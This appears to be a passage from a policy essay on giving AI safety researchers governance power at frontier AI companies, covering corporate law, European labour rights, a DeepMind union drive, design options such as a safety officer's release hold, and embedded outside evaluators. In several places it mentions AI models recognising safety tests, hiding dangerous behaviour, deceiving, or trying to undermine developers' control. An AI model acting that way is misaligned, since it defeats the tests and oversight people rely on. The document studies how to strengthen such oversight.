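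OpenAI's commercial business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so an employee director of either must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and its stated public purpose. She could therefore vote for six more weeks of testing to protect the public, even if shareholders lost money. Members of the public could not sue a board that ignored their safety, because only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can enforce the balancing duty. Under Delaware law, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in this balancing, so a researcher with $10 million in shares could still vote.

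A board seat would give a researcher much better access to information than most researchers have. If management withheld test results, she could ask a Delaware court to order their release, if her request was reasonably related to her work as a director. She generally could not share confidential board discussions with the colleagues who chose her, which would make it hard for them to judge her work. The other directors could also openly form a committee without her.

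Unlike a German employee director, a researcher on the board would normally keep her seat if the company dismissed her from her research job. If the company wanted her to leave both roles at once, it would have to arrange this in advance, for example with a resignation letter that takes effect when her employment ends. The other directors could not vote her off the board, but shareholders usually could.

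### Independence rules

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most directors of a listed company to be independent. Anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years does not count as independent. An employee director can't sit on the audit committee, and normally can't sit on the committees that set executives' pay and nominate directors. The exchanges have no rules about safety committees, so an employee director could sit on one.

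On a board of seven, these rules leave at most three seats for insiders. At Anthropic, the founders can fill three seats and the trust four. If the trust gave one of its seats to a staff researcher, at least one of the founders' choices would have to be an outsider. Newly listed companies have a year to meet the requirement for an independent majority, and a company is exempt if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors.

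California has a similar limit for charities formed under its nonprofit law. No more than 49% of the directors may be people whom the charity has paid in the past year for work other than serving as a director, or close relatives of those people. A board of nine could include four of them. The limit is probably only a weak obstacle to putting researchers on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation is a Delaware corporation, so the limit may not apply to it directly. The limit also covers people paid by the charity itself, and OpenAI's researchers work for the commercial business. California's attorney general could still object to a board full of OpenAI employees, because the foundation has to oversee their employer.

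### Offices in Germany, France and Britain

Labour law depends mostly on where people work, so a US company's staff in Europe can have much stronger rights than its staff at home. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced offices in Munich and Paris. Staff in Munich could elect a works council, and the company would have to pay for it. In France, a company with at least 11 employees must hold elections for a social and economic committee. Once the company has 50 employees, management must consult the committee before introducing important new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's pilot of AI tools because the company had started the pilot before the consultation ended.

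Neither body could stop a parent company in San Francisco from releasing a model. The German and French laws on employee directors cover companies based in those countries, so they would not require the American parent to put employees on its board either.

British law comes closer to giving safety researchers what they need. In a company with at least 50 employees, 2% of them (and at least 15 people) can require it to negotiate an agreement on how it will inform and consult employees. At a company of 1,200, that is 24 people. If the negotiations fail, the default rules give elected representatives a right to information about how the company's activities are likely to develop. This might include a planned release, although the company could keep the details confidential.

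### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Researchers at Google DeepMind's London office are seeking union recognition instead. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite want to represent them jointly. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that in May, CWU members there voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Because only members voted, the result is little evidence of what their colleagues outside the union want. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionize.

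Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. If the talks failed, according to Reuters, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that an election covering 1,200 employees was approaching, and that the union would win if more people voted yes than no.

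The campaign grew out of anger that in 2025 Google dropped its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The organizers want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse certain projects on moral grounds. According to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management argues that negotiations can cover only pay, hours and holidays. Those subjects are the legal minimum when the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, and the request in Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* is limited to them. But an employer and a union are free to agree on other subjects, so Google could accept both demands.

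The right to refuse a project is probably easier to pursue than an ethics body, because the union can present it as a term of employment. It would let a researcher keep her own work out of a weapon, but Google could give the project to someone else. An ethics body could do more if it could put a project on hold or if the project needed its consent, but the organizers do not seem to have said publicly whether they want either power.

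Google employees can join the Alphabet Workers Union, which staff founded in 2021, but it has no general right to bargain for Google's researchers. Even a union with that right probably couldn't force an employer to negotiate over a model's release, because American employers generally don't have to bargain over what they sell. Union membership is also rare in the field, at 3.7% in computer and mathematical occupations according to official figures cited by Steinhorn. A DeepMind employee told her that some people at Anthropic were interested in organizing too, partly because they worried that its corporate governance would concentrate power.

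## Which arrangements fit a frontier AI developer?

Under US law, an AI company can give its researchers governance power in at least five practical ways. One is a board seat, which researchers including Sutskever have held at AI companies. No frontier AI developer seems to have tried any of the other four in full. The table describes one workable version of each design.

| Design | Who chooses, and for how long | Access | Power | Who can overrule | Protection from dismissal |
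|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed director | Board nominates and shareholders elect; one year, renewable | Board papers, and more on request | One vote in seven | The other directors | Keeps the seat if she loses her research job, but nothing protects the job |
| Elected director | Research staff elect, and a body that controls a seat appoints the winner; one three-year term | Same | Same | Same | Same, plus a contract that lets only an arbitrator approve her dismissal |
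| Safety committee with notified override | Board approves five staff and two outsiders; three years | All test results, and the staff who ran the tests | Written advice before a release | Chief executive, after sending reasons to the state attorney general | Members leave early only if the board agrees |
| Safety officer with a hold | Independent directors; one four-year term | Everything, including the model's raw outputs | A hold of up to 14 days | Board's safety committee, which can lift or extend the hold | Independent directors can remove her, but only for misconduct or incompetence |
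| Elected council | Researchers elect nine colleagues; two years | Release plan, test summaries and the report to the chief executive | An opinion, which management must answer before deciding | Chief executive | An arbitrator must approve any dismissal during the term or the year after |

Suppose the company plans to release its model in nine days because a rival will launch in ten. Ruth, a safety researcher, thinks the model recognised the main safety test as a test, and she wants six weeks to build a better one. Karl, who designed the test, has seen the same signs in earlier models that turned out to be harmless, and he thinks the delay would teach the company very little. Both are competent and honest. With none of the five designs in place, the chief executive would read a summary of the results and decide whether to delay the release.

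### A researcher on the board

The appointed director might be a former head of research, who would at least know what results to ask for. Management may tell her in its papers only that the model passed, so she will hear about the dispute if Ruth calls her or if she asks for the full results. She needs three more votes to delay the release, but with them the board can delay it for as long as it likes.

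She could influence far more than her own vote. If no other director can read a test transcript, the others will probably all follow her, so a great deal depends on whether she is right. She may have hired Karl, or led the model's training. Management can also influence who holds the seat by nominating agreeable researchers and dropping awkward ones after a year.

An elected director would probably hear from both Ruth and Karl within hours, since both can vote for her successor. She has one of the board's seven votes, and she can't tell either of them what the board discussed.

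The weak point is who elects the researchers' representative. Suppose 1,000 researchers vote, of whom 850 build models and 150 work on safety. Even if every safety researcher supports a candidate who promises to slow down risky launches, she needs at least 351 votes from the builders to win a majority, and many of them own shares and have spent two years on the model. One remedy is to let the safety researchers nominate two candidates and have all the researchers choose between them. German companies use a similar method to fill the supervisory board seat for senior staff.

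The Brookings commentary proposes an elected director and asks readers to imagine how the discussion about firing a chief executive might have gone with one present. Because 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, that director would probably have voted to keep Altman. The commentary also argues that staff have less incentive than their leaders to maximise the company's stock value. Their incentive may be smaller, but that is not very reassuring about people whose holdings at Anthropic averaged $43.9 million. The argument that staff have less ego at stake in changing their minds seems stronger.

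*Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's set of proposals for making AI companies more democratic, cites the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks, which created employee shares with ten votes each when it listed in 2021. The Project expects these shares to give employees majority control of the board over time. But such shares give the most votes to the employees with the most stock, who are usually founders and executives, so they tie votes more closely to financial stakes when safety decisions ought to depend on those stakes less. The Project also warns that employees can't necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest when a small elite stands to gain a lot financially.

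### A committee that management has to answer

The safety committee meets on day two. Ruth and Karl each present the transcripts, and on day four the committee advises that the test is inadequate. The chief executive can still release the model on time, but the rules require three days' notice to the attorney general, with the committee's advice and the reasons for rejecting it. The chief executive would have to sign that document, which would look terrible after an accident, and might well accept a two-week delay instead.

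British nuclear operators work under a similar rule, and their experience suggests where this one would fail. A committee split four to three may write something so mild that management can treat it as a comment and not notify anyone. The attorney general's office may also have no one who can judge a dispute about test recognition within three days.

OpenAI already has a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, that it could make more independent. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that the board relies for its information on groups whose members the chief executive controls. If the staff who run the tests see a danger and the Safety Advisory Group disagrees, the group can recommend doing nothing. Caputo proposed that the board ratify the group's members, protect them from removal, and pay for their work from a fund that doesn't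 depend on the company's growth.

The model for protected safety staff is the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. It funds itself from interest on government securities, so it doesn't have to ask politicians for money. Caputo concedes that protected safety staff would add friction and that American courts have been turning against independent agencies. In 2025, President Trump dismissed a National Labor Relations Board member who had similar legal protection. A company's internal protections would be even easier to undo, because the board that wrote them can usually change them.

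*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. Whether decisions bind was the crucial choice at Axon, which makes Tasers. In 2022, its ethics board voted 8–4 against a limited trial of Taser-carrying drones for the police. Axon then announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. It paused the project after an outcry, but nine board members resigned anyway. Axon was free to ignore the vote without explaining itself to anyone outside the company. A notified override would have required it to explain.

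### A safety officer with a hold

Ruth takes the transcripts to the safety officer, who reads them and places a hold on day two. Unless the board's safety committee lifts it, the hold lasts until day 16, and the rival launches first. The committee can meet on day five, hear Karl, and lift the hold in time for the planned launch. If it finds Ruth more convincing, it can extend the hold to cover her six weeks. This is the only one of the five designs in which a single staff researcher can stop the release alone.

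Two weeks may seem too short when Ruth wants six, but the early part of an investigation often teaches the most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is hiding something dangerous. Two weeks of rougher tests would find the danger 70% of the time if it is there, and six weeks would find it 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The chance of danger after a clean result is then:

| Testing | Chance that the model is still dangerous |
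|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Two weeks, nothing found | 3.2% |
| Six weeks, nothing found | 1.1% |

A two-week hold removes about three-quarters of the risk that a six-week hold would remove. Neither brings the risk below the 1% limit in the earlier example of a catastrophic release, so the committee would have good reason to extend the hold for a model that dangerous.

The officer could fail by never using the power. Every hold loses her some goodwill, and a company that wants a quiet officer can pick someone reluctant to use the power or keep her short of staff. She could also use it so often that the committee lifts her holds without reading them. Because she is protected from removal, the company could be left with an officer of poor judgement for up to four years, but the committee can limit the harm by lifting her holds. She should be able to stop releases but not approve them, since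 approving them would create a conflict of interest.

Her design depends on a board committee that can meet within days. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Freeman and Lazear's model suggests that a company would be tempted to drop such a committee when competition gets fiercer, and a legal requirement would prevent that. The proposal covers only startups, so lawmakers would need to widen it to include Google.

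An officer who deals with urgent disputes can miss slow problems. Schuett has proposed a separate internal audit team to find them. The team would report directly to the board, independently of senior management, and check whether the company's risk management works. It could also take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that the team would cost money and add friction, and that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits.

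Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* describes internal audit as part of a wider scheme used by many banks and other large companies. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, risk and compliance specialists help and challenge those teams, and internal audit checks both groups. An audit team could hardly have settled Ruth's argument with Karl in nine days. But a year earlier it might have noticed that no one at the company was responsible for checking whether models recognise when they are being tested, much as no one was responsible for evaluating MCAS as a whole.

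### An elected council

The council sees the release plan and the summary for the chief executive on day one. One of its nine members notices that the summary leaves out Ruth's doubts and asks why. The council hears both researchers and sends its opinion on day five. The chief executive replies in writing on day eight and releases the model the next day. The council has made sure that the chief executive knows about the dispute, which is a gain, but it can delay the release only until it gets a reply.

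It could easily divide along the same lines as Ruth and Karl. The chief executive would then have two expert opinions and would probably choose the convenient one. Members can also lose interest if management never follows their advice.

Brookings suggests something like a works council for AI staff, which would advise executives and could insist that the company consult people its products affect. The Collective Intelligence Project wants worker-run committees with a say in decisions that managers usually make, and would draw members from the whole workforce, including support staff. A wide electorate makes sense for decisions about what the company should build, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

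The Collective Intelligence Project also proposes two bodies that would draw on people from outside the staff. A stakeholder council of experts and members of the public, with rotating membership, would take on the company's most divisive questions and might hold a board seat. Evaluation juries of specialists would score how serious a test result is when it is unclear whether the result is acceptable. If Ruth and Karl agreed that the model could help an amateur with 5% of the steps in making a weapon, but disagreed about whether that was too much, a jury could decide better than either of them. It would have to be a standing jury, since nobody could recruit and brief one in nine days.

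### What critics could fairly say

The obvious objection to these designs is that they cause delay. If a company adopted several and ran them one after another, the committee's four days, the three days' notice and the council's five days would total twelve, which is more time than the company has. Running them at the same time would avoid most of this delay. Brookings replies that sharing power with staff can make companies faster, and the Finnish productivity figures are consistent with this. But those figures come from representatives who could rarely block anything, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a hold.

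Leaks are a more awkward problem, because the people who most need the evidence could also do the most damage by sharing it. A council that sees only summaries adds little risk at OpenAI, where any employee can already ask for a summary. The committee and the officer need raw transcripts and perhaps details of how the model works, so a company has more reason to vet them and keep their number small. It should also write down exactly whom they may talk to, because disagreement about this can end in dismissal, as it did at OpenAI.

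Elections can produce factions. A safety slate and a product slate could each try to control the council, and the losers might then stop cooperating with it. Reserving some seats for each group would guarantee that both are represented but could make the division permanent. The appointed designs avoid these problems but give more control to whoever makes the appointments.

The most serious objection is that these bodies could shield management from blame. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report, so a safety committee that raises no objection after a two-hour meeting lowers the board's legal risk from a release without making the model any safer for the public. Executives could also tell reporters that the company's own scientists had agreed to the release. A company could reduce this problem by having the committee list unresolved doubts and never certify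 that a model is safe. Every member should also be able to attach a dissent that the board must read.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

A company can also let outside researchers in to examine its work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The six evaluators have desks, company equipment, and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

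METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto a report. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026, in Ukrainian) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified. But Anthropic decides what falls within the categories, as EconoTimes notes.

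The first test of these terms came quickly, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and how much evidence is missing, but can't check the reasoning.

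OpenAI's programme, announced a month later, is more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves who comes in and decides what they see. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. However, the Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly.

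Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, but it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

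The rules on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

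Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme as a step nobody had forced OpenAI to take, but argued that it falls short of Altman's promise in September of employee-level access. Mowshowitz also thought the work of the fourth assessor, Goodfire, looked a lot like a contract job, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice for security flaws but harder to justify for a finding that a released model had passed a bad test.

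Even so, the terms have improved. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it (METR, 2026).

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the idea that METR could be such a check a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, and it acknowledges that some have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no cash from the companies, but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also objects to Anthropic's comparison of the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send them away.

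The objection about authority seems right. The one about friendship fairly describes the risk, but METR's record so far doesn't suggest that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey it relied on. Anthropic later gave METR deeper access. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. The proposal might answer some of Gyges's points.

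At Anthropic, Ruth could walk over to the METR team, show them the transcripts, and get a view on the disputed test from people who have seen many like it. At OpenAI she might first need the company's approval, and after what happened to Korbak she might decide not to ask. The assessors couldn't stop the release at either company. Under terms like Transluce's, they also couldn't publish a warning about the model while it was still internal, so the public would learn of the problem after the launch at the earliest.

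Outside assessors therefore complement inside power but can't replace it. They can tell the public things that an employee would lose her job for saying. But they leave after a few weeks or stay only as long as the company allows, and they often depend on insiders to tell them where to look. They would be most useful combined with a hold. If the safety officer stopped the release on day two, assessors who had worked with neither Ruth nor Karl could examine the disputed test for a week and give the board's safety committee their opinion.

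### Matching the design to the decision

No single design suits every decision a frontier AI developer makes, and the grounds for choosing between them vary a lot in quality.

| Decision | Best fit | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Safety officer's hold, with the board's safety committee deciding | Mostly analogy with NASA and economic theory, plus a little evidence from OpenAI |
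| Internal use | The same hold, and a short pause that any researcher can trigger | Evidence that the problem is real, but none yet that the remedy works |
| Security | Small safety committee with notified override | Analogy with nuclear operators |
| Research direction | Elected council, and an elected director if the company will accept one | Evidence from ordinary companies in Finland |
| Incident disclosure | A fixed duty to report, which the safety officer carries out | Analogy with aviation and British public spending |

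The two delays at OpenAI suggest that a board committee can hold back a model's release, though they don't show that a researcher on the staff could. The argument for the officer rests on the asymmetry between stopping and proceeding, and on examples such as Starliner.

A power that begins shortly before release would come too late for many of the worst problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The officer's hold should therefore also cover training and internal use. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on an automated alarm, but a company could also let any researcher trigger a pause of perhaps 24 hours, which would continue after that only if the officer confirmed it. Such pauses would be far less disruptive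 than a missed launch, so the company could tolerate more false alarms.

Security decisions, such as how to protect a model from theft, are a poor fit for an elected council because the details would help a thief. Security can also be expensive, as Anthropic's delay in training showed, so executives have a reason to do too little, and a few trusted experts should be able to challenge them. Those experts should include security specialists, because people who know how to train a model don't necessarily know how to protect it.

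Research direction is different because there is no single moment when someone could stop it and no test it has to pass. The relevant knowledge is also spread across hundreds of people, each with a project to defend. An officer with a veto would probably favour her own field, while a council can at least collect the competing views. Judging by Finland, though, the council would have little effect on where the money goes. To influence spending, researchers need a director, who can vote on the budget.

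The safest arrangement for incident disclosure gives nobody at the company a choice about whether to report. Boeing's engineers could keep a concern inside the company, but British accounting officers have to send their papers to Parliament. A safety officer should have a similar duty to report each qualifying incident to the state herself and copy in the embedded assessors, who could later publish whether the report was complete.
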